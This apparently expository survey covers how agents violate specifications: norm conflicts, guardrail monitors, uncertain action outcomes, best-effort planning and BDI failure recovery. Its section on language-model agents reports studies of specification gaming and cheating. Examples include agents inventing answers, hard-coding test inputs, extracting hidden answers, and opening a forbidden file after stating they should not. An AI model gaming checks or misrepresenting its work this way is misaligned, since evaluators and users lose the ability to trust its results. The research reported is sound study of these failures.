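This plan is correct given the weights, but a designer who chose them could easily fail to foresee it. With a discount factor of 0.995, the total would be 203.98, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether future violations should count for less. Their method also requires the agent to know the probability of every outcome, and the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of norms.

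The detour now makes the warehouse robot one minute late, which carries a penalty of 5 units. The robot takes the detour if the penalty for entering the occupied aisle is higher, and drives into the traffic if it is lower. Either way, it breaks a rule because it has no compliant plan, unlike an agent that has one and breaks a rule for gain.

### The travel-expense example

A specification can be free of conflicts and still leave out something the designer cares about. In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company's travel expenses. A traveller submits a claim and marks the trip as customer-facing or internal. An expense handler checks the documentation of customer-facing claims, and a manager decides on internal ones.

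The traveller's goal is to have the claim approved. The process cannot verify the category, so the traveller can pick whichever is more likely to succeed. If the documentation is good, that category is "customer-facing", because the handler aims to approve well-documented claims. The traveller satisfies all 18 formulas in the process specification. Most of them concern the order of steps, and none connects the category to the purpose of the trip.

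In *Agentic Business Process Management*, Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations should let agents make their own decisions within a frame of process rules and shared goals. De Giacomo and colleagues make this precise by defining a guardrail as the set of strategies that an agent may use, given the process rules and its goal. A monitor checks whether any allowed strategy could have produced the history. If none could, the monitor raises an alarm and attributes the violation to the agent's last move. Building the monitor can take doubly exponential time, but running it takes time proportional to the length of the history.

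The allowed strategies depend on who makes the decisions and what the agents assume about one another. De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish three settings.

| Setting | How the agents' strategies come about | The traveller's choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Central control | One controller chooses for everyone, and has the manager approve all internal claims | Customer-facing if the documentation is good, otherwise internal |
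| Decentralized, explicit assumptions | The traveller assumes that the handler approves good documentation and returns poor documentation, and that the manager denies every claim | Always customer-facing |
| Decentralized, implicit assumptions | Each agent uses a best-effort strategy and assumes that the others do too | Customer-facing if the documentation is good, otherwise internal |

The purpose of the trip does not affect the category in any of these settings. With the explicit assumptions, the guardrail even sets off the alarm when a traveller truthfully marks an internal trip as internal, because the traveller can then no longer guarantee approval, which puts the move outside the allowed strategies. To repair the process, the designer would have to add a rule about the purpose of the trip and give somebody a way to check that purpose, for example by asking for the customer's name.

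### Specification gaming in language-model agents

The planners described so far search a formal model. Many current agents instead run on a large language model, which receives its task in ordinary language and chooses commands, file edits or messages one after another. In practice, their specification is the instruction plus whatever test or rating measures the result. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, define specification gaming as an action that scores highly on the evaluation but was not intended by the developers or users.

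Earlier public tests, many of them from 2025, tended to cover a single game, such as chess, or a narrow set of coding tricks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one of these five, the agent has to complete several tasks stored in files, but one file is empty. The checking program verifies only that every task has an answer in roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read this program and then invented a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, which involves sales, the agent can reach its quota only by recording sales that do not count. All the frontier models tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often.

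Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for high-scoring answers. The trained models gamed their specifications between 32% and 170% more often. The relative increase averaged 301% across models in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The models may have learned similar tricks from coding problems in their training, but the experiment cannot separate this from a more general effect of learning to reason.

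*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 30 longer programming tasks, ranging from a small data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can run a visible set of tests that each check one feature. A hidden set checks whether the features work together, as the written specification requires. *SpecBench* measures gaming as the difference between the pass rates on the two sets.

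The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the visible test inputs in a lookup table.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested nine agents in ten categories of work. In most categories, the task makes clear that the agent should do its own work, and a planted clue leads to an answer it should not use. For example, an agent asked to use visual evidence to work out where a photograph was taken may find that the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the clue. One category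 instead measures how far the agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views.

Averaged over the categories, the cheating rate was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 46% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 47% for GPT-6 Astra. The other five agents scored between 70% and 78%, with Grok 4.7 highest. Rates varied widely by task. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every episode of office work but in only 2% of board games. The software around the model also affects the rate. Excluding the category on users' views, Muse Spark 1.3's average rose from 42% to 97% when Phan and colleagues replaced its maker's software with a general-purpose version. A low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that were planted for it.

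Gaming also makes it harder to measure what an agent can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's standard test software, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

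METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), 71 hours when it discarded them (13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Only five of the 228 tasks in its test suite take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder, and discarding the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks with no data.

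### Misreading or knowing exploitation

A tool such as slugs cannot knowingly exploit a specification, because it has no information about the designer's intentions beyond the formulas. When its robot parks in a corner forever, the error is entirely in the specification. A language model, however, has learned from text what people usually mean by their instructions, so it may have understood what the user wanted and still done something else.

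Whether an action is acceptable can depend on the task. Phan and colleagues point out that an agent may reasonably consult an existing proof when a user just wants a theorem proved, but not when the user is assessing its ability to prove theorems. An agent can misread the task by mistaking one of these situations for the other.

Changing a task's wording can show how much of the behaviour comes from misreading. Phan and colleagues reworded a chess task that asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which could suggest that agents were allowed to use a chess engine. Cheating fell sharply when the task instead asked agents to show their chess ability against other players. METR also believes that the exact wording of its instructions can affect cheating rates.

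Misread instructions cannot explain every case, because some agents cheat even when explicitly told not to. Phan and colleagues added a reminder to the instructions, either "Don't cheat!" or a request that the agent do its own work. These reminders often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked to do its own work.

An agent's recorded reasoning can be stronger evidence that it understood what was meant. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's abilities. After seven failed checks, it found a file of a colleague's designs and wrote that it should not look at them because using them would misrepresent its own abilities. Its next command opened the file. This is hard to describe as a misunderstanding, since the agent had just stated the expectation correctly.

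Records of a model's reasoning are not always conclusive. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models mention exploitable features of a task more often after reinforcement learning, but could not tell whether the models reasoned about these features more or only wrote more of that reasoning down. They also acknowledge that some of their tasks may be ambiguous, although most tasks had at least one model that rarely gamed them, which suggests that the intended behaviour was clear enough to work out.

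The gap in SpecBench is weaker evidence of intent. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as gaming, but an agent that honestly tries to make a database's features work together and fails will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, as expected if lack of skill accounts for part of the difference. The lookup-table compiler is clearer evidence of intent, because a table of test inputs could never work as a compiler.

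### Checking the specification and asking about it

With a formal specification, a designer can look for many of these faults before the agent runs. A consistency check tests whether any trace satisfies all the requirements together with the action model. It would reveal that the deadline at minute 6 conflicts with the aisle rule. A realizability check is stricter and tests whether some strategy guarantees the goal whatever the environment does within its rules.

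A specification can pass the realizability check and still permit unintended behavior. The request-and-grant specification passes because a system that never gives grants satisfies it. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) therefore also requires that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption. The designer can test this by swapping the roles and checking whether the environment has a strategy that makes the assumption true whatever the system does. The assumption that traffic leaves the aisle fails this test if the robot can block the exit.

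The condition is strict enough to exclude some reasonable assumptions, including the one in the maze. The second robot cannot guarantee its visits there either, because the first could block a corner, but a good strategy still exists. In such cases, a designer can keep the assumption and use the synthesis method of Majumdar and colleagues.

*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes more detailed checks. One computes the positions from which the system can make an assumption false, and another finds assumptions that the specification does not need. The designer compares the results with what they expected. In a similar check for vacuous conditionals, the designer has the planner search for a strategy that keeps "requested" false throughout. Any strategy it finds shows how the robot can avoid its duty.

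These checks do not work on instructions in ordinary language, but a designer can permit a language-model agent to leave a task unfinished. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of invented answers in the data-entry setting fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. A similar option worked less well in the coding settings. Telling agents not to use a particular exploit reduced gaming almost to zero in the sales setting, but designers will rarely know every exploit in advance.

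An agent can also ask for clarification. Bloem and colleagues describe a controller by Li and others that calls a human operator when it may be unable to meet its specification. The controller has to call early enough for the operator to respond, and only when the environment's behavior could lead to failure. The warehouse robot with the impossible deadline could ask at minute 0 whether punctuality or the aisle rule matters more.

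That robot has a reason to ask, because it has found no compliant plan. The robot that parks across the exit doesn't, since its plan satisfies its entire specification. Its designer can make it request approval whenever its plan would make an assumption false or prevent a rule's condition from ever arising.

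## Plan failure when actions do not have the expected outcome

Even if a specification captures exactly what the designer meant, an agent can violate it when an action doesn't have the predicted outcome. The warehouse robot's plan to serve dock B first relies on the door between dock B and dock A. Suppose this door jams one time in ten, and a jam adds 3 minutes to the journey.

| Plan | Door opens (90% of runs) | Door jams (10% of runs) | Average finish |
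|---|---|---|---|
| B first, then A | A at 9, on time | A at 12, two minutes late | 9.3 |
| Detour to A, then B | Both on time, finishes at 11 | Both on time, finishes at 11 | 11 |

The fast plan now misses the deadline at dock A in 10% of runs. The detour plan never misses it, but takes 2 minutes longer than the fast plan does when the door opens. Averaged over all runs, the fast plan saves 1.7 minutes, or 8.5 units. If a missed deadline carries a fixed penalty, the detour becomes the better plan once the penalty exceeds 85 units, because the robot would incur it in one run out of ten.

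With a penalty of 50 units, the robot should accept the risk. The chance of at least one late parcel in 20 runs is still 88%, so one late parcel is weak evidence that the robot planned badly. But a robot whose model assumes the door always opens would choose the same plan and be late just as often, even if the penalty were 1,000 units.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic solutions

Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of solution for actions with uncertain outcomes:

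- A weak solution has some chance of reaching the goal.
- A strong solution reaches the goal whatever the outcomes are.
- A strong cyclic solution reaches the goal by trial and error. Every run always has a possibility of ending, and if it ends, it ends at the goal.

When both deadlines apply, the fast plan is a weak solution and the detour plan is a strong one. Now suppose that the robot has no deadlines and that each push either opens the door or leaves it shut. The plan "push until the door opens" is then a strong cyclic solution but not a strong one, because the door could stay shut at every push.

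The designer has to assume fairness to rule out that endless run. Fairness roughly means that bad luck does not last forever. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) distinguishes two versions. Stochastic fairness means that every possible outcome has a nonzero, possibly unknown, probability. State-action fairness means that if the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome of that action follows infinitely often.

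For a goal that only requires reaching some state, the same policies work under stochastic and state-action fairness. For a temporal goal, a policy can work under one but not the other. Aminof and his co-authors give the example of a small system that moves between a left, a middle and a right position. From either end it goes to the middle, and from the middle it can go either way. If it alternates between left and right forever, both outcomes occur infinitely often, so the run is state-action fair. This run never achieves the goal of visiting left, middle and left in direct succession, but under stochastic fairness the system achieves it with probability 1. They found that several published planning algorithms described as handling state-action fairness were correct only for stochastic fairness.

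Either version of the fairness assumption can be false. If the door has rusted shut, the robot will push it forever, and each push will be the right action according to its model. Fairness also doesn't limit the number of attempts, so it helps little with deadlines. A planner that handles deadlines includes the current minute in the state, so the robot never returns to the same state. Its plan therefore cannot loop back to retry an action from the same state, and any strong cyclic solution must also be strong. If each push fails one time in ten, a robot with time for only two pushes will fail to open the door in 1% of runs.

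### Computing a policy backwards from the goal

A planner can find a strong policy by working backwards from the goal. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) describes the classic construction, in which the planner starts with the set of goal states. At each step, it adds every state in which the agent has an action whose outcomes all lie in the set so far, and records that action. It stops when a step adds nothing new. If the initial state is in the set, the recorded actions form a strong policy. For a weak policy, only one of the action's outcomes needs to lie in the set.

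The goal states are those in which the robot has delivered both parcels on time. The state "at dock A at minute 7 with only parcel B left" is added to the strong set at the next step, because the drive to dock B always takes 4 minutes. The depot at minute 0 is added one step later, because the robot can take the detour. The state "at dock B at minute 3 with only parcel A left" is never added, because driving through the door can lead to a late delivery. That state is in the weak set, however, so a planner that looks only for weak solutions may choose either the detour or the plan that uses the door.

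A strong cyclic policy needs a different calculation, because a state may lead back to itself. One method starts with every action in every state and repeatedly removes actions that could lead to a state from which the goal is unreachable.

The difficulty is the number of states, since thirty facts that can each be true or false give more than a billion. Strong planning is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description for every method.

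*FONDANT* reduces the work in many cases by storing only the smallest sets of true facts from which the agent can succeed. These are enough because goals and preconditions in the planning language require certain facts to be true and never require any to be false. If a policy succeeds from one state, the agent can therefore also succeed from any state that has the same true facts and some others. Aminof and colleagues tested the planner on 222 strong-planning problems from eight domains. In every domain, it solved at least as many problems as leading planners. It was slower on small and medium-sized problems but faster on larger ones.

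### Small risks over long tasks

If each step of a plan succeeds 98% of the time, a 20-step plan succeeds only 67% of the time (0.98 to the power 20), and a 50-step plan 36% of the time. To complete 20 steps with 95% reliability, an agent needs each step to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

These figures assume that the steps fail independently. If one underlying fault, such as a flat battery, caused all the failures, the 20-step plan could succeed 98% of the time. If no two steps ever failed in the same run, it would succeed only 60% of the time. The designer therefore needs to know which causes of failure the steps share, as well as how reliable each step is.

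Retrying failed steps makes a plan much more reliable if the agent notices each failure and the failure does no damage. One retry per step raises the reliability of each step from 98% to 99.96%, and of the whole plan to 99.2%. Retrying does not help when the failure is irreversible, such as a payment sent to the wrong account.

Agents that run on large language models usually have no explicit list of possible outcomes, so evaluators measure their reliability by running them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compared agents' success rates with the time that skilled people need for the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person just under an hour, and 80% of the time on tasks that take about 15 minutes.

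Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, compared these results with a simple model in which an agent has the same risk of failure in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Under this model, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should succeed on 80% of 19-minute tasks and 99% of tasks that take about 52 seconds. The 19-minute prediction is close to the measured 15 minutes. The 52-second figure is an extrapolation, since benchmarks have few tasks short enough or clean enough to test such high success rates.

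By the same arithmetic, if the risk of failure per minute is constant, even METR's tentative time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol would mean 99% reliability only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

Errors may also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so that only execution could go wrong. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. When the researchers put more mistakes into the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes afterwards, and using a larger model did not remove the effect. Models trained to reason at length before answering largely avoided it. For models with this weakness, multiplying out the accuracy of the first few steps overestimates the chance of completing a long task.

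*τ-bench* (2024), a test with simulated customers, measures how often an agent succeeds at the same task every time it tries, because an average success rate doesn't show whether the agent can repeat its successes. In the retail setting, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts but solved fewer than 25% of tasks eight times out of eight. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have solved only about 2% of tasks all eight times. The agent must therefore have handled some tasks consistently and others badly, and a user who tries a task once cannot tell which kind it is.

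More capable models still have this problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) evaluated 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. It measured reliability partly by whether an agent behaves consistently across runs and withstands small changes to its task.

### Durations that the agent cannot choose

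The jamming door can also be described as an action of uncertain length. The robot chooses when to leave dock B, but the journey to dock A can take from 6 to 9 minutes. A simple temporal network with uncertainty represents such problems using the events of a plan, limits on the time between them, and a range for each duration the agent does not control.

A temporal constraint network is dynamically controllable if the agent can meet every time limit by deciding as it goes along, using only the durations it has observed so far. *Handling Contingency in Temporal Constraint Networks* (Vidal and Fargier, 1999) distinguishes this from a stricter condition and a looser one. The stricter condition requires a single timetable, fixed in advance, that works for all possible durations. The looser one requires only that each combination of durations has some timetable that works, though the agent might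 have to know the durations beforehand to choose it.

Suppose that a crane at dock A must be ready no earlier than the robot arrives and no more than 2 minutes later. If the crane takes 1 minute to warm up, no fixed starting time works. If the robot arrives 9 minutes after departing, the crane must be ready at minute 9 or later, but if the robot arrives after 6 minutes, the crane must be ready by minute 8. The problem is still dynamically controllable, because the agent can wait until the robot arrives and then start the crane.

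If warming up takes 3 minutes, waiting no longer works, because the agent must start the crane at least a minute before the robot arrives. If the robot arrives after 6 minutes, the crane must start by minute 5. But the crane is then ready by minute 8, which is too early if the robot takes 9 minutes instead. At minute 5 the agent cannot yet tell these cases apart, so the network is not dynamically controllable. If the agent knew the journey time in advance, it could start the crane 2 minutes before the robot arrives.

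An agent that plans with average durations would miss this. The average journey takes 6.3 minutes, so starting the crane at minute 4 appears safe, but every jam then breaks the requirement. Checking dynamic controllability before the run would reveal the problem, and the check takes much less computation than strong planning in general. *Dynamic Controllability and Dispatchability Relationships* (Morris, 2014) gives an algorithm for it whose running time grows at most with the cube of the number of events.

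### Best-effort strategies

Now suppose builders close the detour. If the robot waits for the aisle, it reaches dock B at minute 13, which is too late. If it serves dock B first, the door may jam. There is therefore no strong solution, and a planner that accepts only strong solutions returns no plan. The robot would stay in the depot, and both parcels would certainly be late.

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021) construct strategies for such cases in *Best-Effort Synthesis*. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment behaviour that the other succeeds against. It strictly dominates the other if it also succeeds against some behaviour that defeats the other. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

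Adding a second route from dock B to dock A, through a gate, shows what this rules out. The new route takes as long as the one through the door, and a jam on either delays the robot by 3 minutes, so it has no time to try both.

| Strategy | Both open | Only the door opens | Only the gate opens | Both jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the aisle | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| B first, then the door | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
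| B first, then the gate | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

Waiting is not a best-effort strategy, because both of the others strictly dominate it. The door and the gate each succeed in a case where the other fails, so neither dominates the other and both are best-effort. This remains true even if the gate jams nine times in ten, because the definition depends on which cases a strategy covers, not on how likely they are. A best-effort robot may therefore head for the gate even though the door is the better route, and its supervisor may not understand why.

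*Best-Effort Synthesis* points out that an environment assumption can settle such a choice. If the designer adds the assumption that the door opens, the door strategy succeeds in every remaining case, but the gate strategy does not. A designer who knows the probabilities can instead have the robot minimize expected cost.

A stricter requirement would be to use a dominant strategy, one that dominates all the others, but none exists here. According to *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), every strategy that guarantees the goal is dominant and every dominant strategy is best-effort, but a best-effort strategy need not be dominant or guarantee the goal.

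A best-effort strategy always exists. An agent with finitely many strategies would reach one by starting with any strategy and switching whenever another strictly dominates it. Each switch adds cases in which the agent succeeds and loses none, so the agent can never return to an earlier strategy and must eventually stop at one that no other strictly dominates.

With unlimited runs, the agent may have infinitely many strategies, and the switching might never end. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) therefore builds the strategy from the histories that may arise. After any history, the agent is in a position to guarantee the goal, to reach it only if the environment responds favorably, or not to reach it at all. A strategy is best-effort exactly when it preserves the best available position after every history it can produce.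 The construction starts with any strategy and corrects it one history at a time, and the limit of these corrections is a best-effort strategy.

The planner combines the goal automaton and the action model into one machine, then computes a strong policy and a weak policy on it. The agent follows the strong policy wherever it applies and the weak policy elsewhere, so it switches to the strong policy if the environment's moves bring it to a state from which it can guarantee the goal. When a strong solution exists from the start, the best-effort strategies are exactly the strong ones, so the designer loses no guarantee by asking for best effort. Best-effort planning also has the same worst-case complexity as strong planning, doubly exponential in the size of a temporal goal and exponential in the size of the action model.

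De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that builds an arch from blocks while a person can move them. The person can always take the arch apart, so a standard synthesis tool would report that the task is impossible. A best-effort robot builds anyway and uses any helpful or careless move the person makes. Someone who keeps removing a block to signal that the robot should stop may be surprised to see it continue, because the robot's model represents the removal only as one of the possible outcomes.

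Best effort also gives the agent no guidance once the goal is out of reach. All strategies are then equally good, so the agent may take any action that its model allows. If the door jams and parcel A can no longer arrive by minute 10, a best-effort robot has no reason to deliver it at minute 12. It might stop at the door, or drive around until its battery runs out. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) addresses this by arranging goals in tiers of increasing difficulty. The agent guarantees as many tiers as it can and uses any cooperation from the environment to reach more. The robot's lowest tier could be "deliver both parcels eventually", with the deadlines in higher tiers.

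### Mistaken and outdated models

All these guarantees hold only for the outcomes in the model. The detour plan is strong because the model doesn't include the possibility of a fallen pallet on the detour. If a pallet blocks the road, the robot will be late even though the planner proved the plan correct.

The model can also be wrong about when things happen. Hofmann and Claßen (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, note that many methods assume the agent and the environment take turns. Their example is a robot that serves coffee while customers may order at any time. Several customers could order before the robot moves again, and a policy computed for alternating turns does not cover that case. Hofmann and Claßen instead let the environment take any number of actions in a row and look for a policy that meets the goal regardless.

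Even when the list of outcomes is complete, their probabilities may be uncertain. A designer who has seen the door jam twice in 20 journeys would estimate the rate at 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. This uncertainty affects the choice of plan, because the penalty above which the detour is better is 85 units at a rate of 10%, about 18 at 30%, and 985 at 1%. A robot that always takes the detour may seem too cautious to someone who has watched the door open 20 times in a row.

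The rate can also change after the designer has measured it. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, extends the BDI language Gwendolen so that an agent can revise the descriptions of its own actions. After each action, the agent compares its current beliefs with the postconditions in the action's description. It records the result and any changes it observed, using a log of fixed length. If the log contains enough recent failures of the same action, the agent replaces that action's postconditions.

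The agent chooses the replacement by giving each recorded failure a weight, starting at 1 for the oldest and rising by 1 for each later failure. It adds up the weights for each distinct result and adopts the result with the highest total. In one example, an agent tries to move from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1 and fails four times. The first two attempts leave it at waypoint 3, and the last two leave it where it started. The totals are 1 + 2 = 3 for arriving at waypoint 3 and 3 + 4 = 7 for not moving, so the agent concludes that the action now does nothing.

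The agent then uses a planner to replace the faulty step in its plans. Even if the agent has identified the failure correctly, it can recover only if another route exists. Stringer and colleagues tested this on a route with five waypoints, after changing the first move so that it ended at the wrong waypoint. The planner found a working replacement in 3 of 10 runs when each extra route between waypoints had a 10% chance of being available, and in at least 9 of 10 when the chance was 60% or more.

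The repaired plans can be hard to read. In one, the agent still begins with the action "move from 0 to 1", because it has learned that this action takes it to waypoint 2. An engineer who checks the plan against the original action names would conclude that the agent is about to repeat its mistake.

The failure threshold affects how often the agent mistakes bad luck for a lasting change. Suppose the warehouse robot's log holds its last five trips through the door, and the door still has a 10% chance of jamming on each trip. If one jam is enough to change the description, five trips have a 41% chance of triggering a false alarm. If the robot requires four jams, the chance falls to about 0.05%. But if the door deteriorates until it jams half the time, five trips have only a 19% chance of producing the four jams needed to reveal the change.

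Stringer and colleagues consider a poorly chosen threshold a minor problem, because further failures would lead the agent to correct the description again. This correction works when an action has settled into a new behaviour. But the method learns only one outcome for each action, so neither description would fit a door that jams half the time, and the robot might switch between them. The method also relies on accurate perception, so an agent with a faulty position sensor could wrongly conclude that its actions have changed.

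### Contingent policies, slack and stated assumptions

A designer can prepare for some of these failures with a contingent policy, which specifies different actions for different outcomes. The policy helps only if the agent learns the outcome while it still has a choice. It would not help the robot that finds the door jammed on its way from dock B, because the robot then has no other way to reach dock A in time.

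With a sensor that reports the door's condition to the depot, the robot could serve dock B first when the door works and take the detour when it is jammed. If the door's condition doesn't change before the robot reaches it, both parcels always arrive on time, and the average finishing time is 9.2 minutes. This is 1.8 minutes less than always taking the detour, so the sensor is worth 9 units per run. The supervisor should be able to see the sensor reading too, or the robot will seem to change its route one day in ten for no reason.

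Slack is spare time that absorbs a delay. The fast plan has one minute of slack at dock A, but a jam delays it by three minutes. If the designer can move the dock A deadline to minute 12, the fast plan becomes a strong solution. If the deadline is fixed, the designer can have the planner allow three minutes for a possible jam. The planner then predicts that the fast plan will reach dock A at minute 12, after the deadline, and chooses the detour.

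It is better to add slack only to the steps whose durations vary, because adding the same margin everywhere can be worse than adding none. If the designer brings both deadlines forward by 3 minutes, the robot must reach dock A by minute 7 and dock B by minute 9. The detour plan reaches dock B at minute 11, so the planner rejects it too, although no part of it passes through the door. The robot then has no plan for a problem it can solve with certainty.

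Writing assumptions down also lets people check them. They can compare the statement "the door never delays the robot by more than 3 minutes" with maintenance records, and a designer can see which plans depend on it. It is much easier to overlook an assumption when the only sign of it is an outcome missing from the action model.

The designer must also specify what the agent should do if an assumption turns out to be false. Aminof and colleagues show that a best-effort strategy can lose all its obligations at that point, as in the flight control system when the 101st plane arrives. Similarly, a robot with the 3-minute assumption could have no obligations left if the door stays shut for an hour. A separate requirement to deliver every parcel eventually, which does not depend on the door, would give the robot a reason to replan.

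## How recovery from failure adds further unpredictability

When the warehouse robot finds the door to dock A jammed, it can push again, switch to another plan from its library, repair the part of its plan that uses the door, or make a new plan from its current state. Any of these may let it complete the delivery, but they also make the robot harder to predict, because its behaviour now depends on which step failed, what it had already tried and the state of the world at that moment.

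### What a BDI agent does when a step fails

In most BDI systems, a failed step ends the whole plan that contains it. The agent then picks another plan for the same goal from its library, choosing among those that apply now and that it has not already tried. The goal fails only when no untried plan applies. If that goal was a step in a larger plan, the larger plan fails too, and the agent repeats the procedure one level up.

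*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to get home. It can take the train if one is due, cycle if it has a bicycle and it isn't raining, or catch the bus. Suppose it sets out for the bus in the rain and finds that the drivers are on strike. If the rain has stopped by then, it may cycle home, although cycling was not an option when it left. If the rain continues, it may have no plan left. The same failure can therefore lead to different behaviour, depending on conditions at the time.

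A planner that reaches a dead end can go back and try something else without having changed the world, because it has only explored predicted states. A BDI agent has already acted when its plan fails, so its second plan starts from whatever situation the first one left behind.

### Counting the traces

A small tree of goals and plans shows how much this adds. Suppose the robot has two plans for delivering a parcel to dock A:

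- Drive to the door, open it, and unload.
- Drive to the gate, open it, and unload.

Opening the door is a subgoal with two plans, pushing it or calling the porter. The robot can open the gate with a badge or over the intercom, and any action can fail.

Without failure handling, the first failed action ends the run. The door plan can then succeed in two ways, one for each method of opening the door. It can fail in five ways: the drive fails, either method fails, or the unloading fails after either method has worked. The gate plan has the same structure, so there are 14 possible traces, of which 4 are successes.

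With failure handling, the robot can open the door in four ways, because each method may work at once or after the other has failed. It can fail to open the door in two ways, by trying both methods in either order. The door plan as a whole can now succeed in four ways and fail in seven. The robot may start with either plan, which gives these totals:

| Course of the run | Traces |
|---|---|
| The first plan succeeds | 2 × 4 = 8 |
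| The first plan fails and the second succeeds | 2 × 7 × 4 = 56 |
| Both plans fail | 2 × 7 × 7 = 98 |

The total has risen from 14 to 162 traces. Winikoff and Cranefield list all of them for a tree of this shape. They also built the tree in JACK, an industrial BDI platform, and forced it through every combination of choices and failures, which produced the same 162 traces.

Some of these traces look so absurd that an observer would report a fault, even though the robot is following its plan library exactly. If the robot comes through the door and then fails to unload, its door plan has failed. Instead of trying to unload again, it leaves the dock, drives round to the gate and comes back to the same dock.

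Most of these traces are rare. If each action fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, failure handling raises the chance of a successful delivery from 85.7% to 99.0%. A supervisor watching 50 runs would see an action fail in about seven of them. There are 158 different traces with at least one failed action, so the supervisor would have seen very few of the ways the robot can recover.

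The number of traces becomes enormous in larger trees. Winikoff and Cranefield derive formulas for trees in which every goal has the same number of plans and every plan above the bottom level has the same number of subgoals. They also count the traces for a less regular tree, taken from a business-process application at the carmaker Daimler.

| Tree | Successful traces without failure handling | Successful traces with it |
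|---|---|---|
| 21 goals, two plans each | 128 | about 6.3 × 10¹² |
| 91 goals, three plans each | 1,594,323 | about 1.0 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| Daimler application, 57 goals | 294,912 | about 9.7 × 10¹¹ to 3.0 × 10²⁰ |

The range for Daimler depends on whether each plan at the bottom of the tree has one action or four. The real plans were more complicated, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Many of these traces contain an implausible number of failures, but excluding them still leaves far too many to examine. In the tree with 91 goals, about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful traces have failures in at most a tenth of their actions.

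In return, failure handling makes the agent much more reliable. If each action in that tree fails 5% of the time, the agent misses its top-level goal in 72% of runs without failure handling and in 0.8% with it. This assumes that the agent always has another plan that applies. If there is also a 5% chance that no plan applies each time the agent looks for one, it misses the goal in 12.8% of runs. A designer who wants a robust agent should therefore check that its fallback plans will be usable when the agent needs them.

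### What the counts mean for testing

Testers sometimes require at least one test for every path through a program. Testing a whole BDI agent this way is infeasible, because even tens of thousands of tests would cover almost none of 10¹³ paths. Ordinary programs can also have many paths, but Winikoff and Cranefield calculate that a loop-free program with 62 statements has at most about 7 billion. The smallest tree in the table, with 62 actions, has nearly a thousand times as many successful traces, without counting failed ones.

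Covering every path is demanding, so a tester could instead check only that every action both succeeds and fails at least once. Four well-chosen runs are enough to do this for the robot's small tree. But this weaker test misses faults that depend on the order of events. The gate plan might work when the robot comes from the depot but fail when it arrives from dock A with a half-unloaded parcel. Winikoff and Cranefield prefer to count paths because an agent's earlier actions can affect how its later plans turn out.

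Runs in which the agent fails altogether are especially hard to test. There are more possible failed runs than successful ones, but they seldom occur, so a tester has to cause the failures deliberately. Testing each subgoal separately helps less than it would in ordinary software, because it is hard to reproduce all the situations in which the agent might pursue that subgoal.

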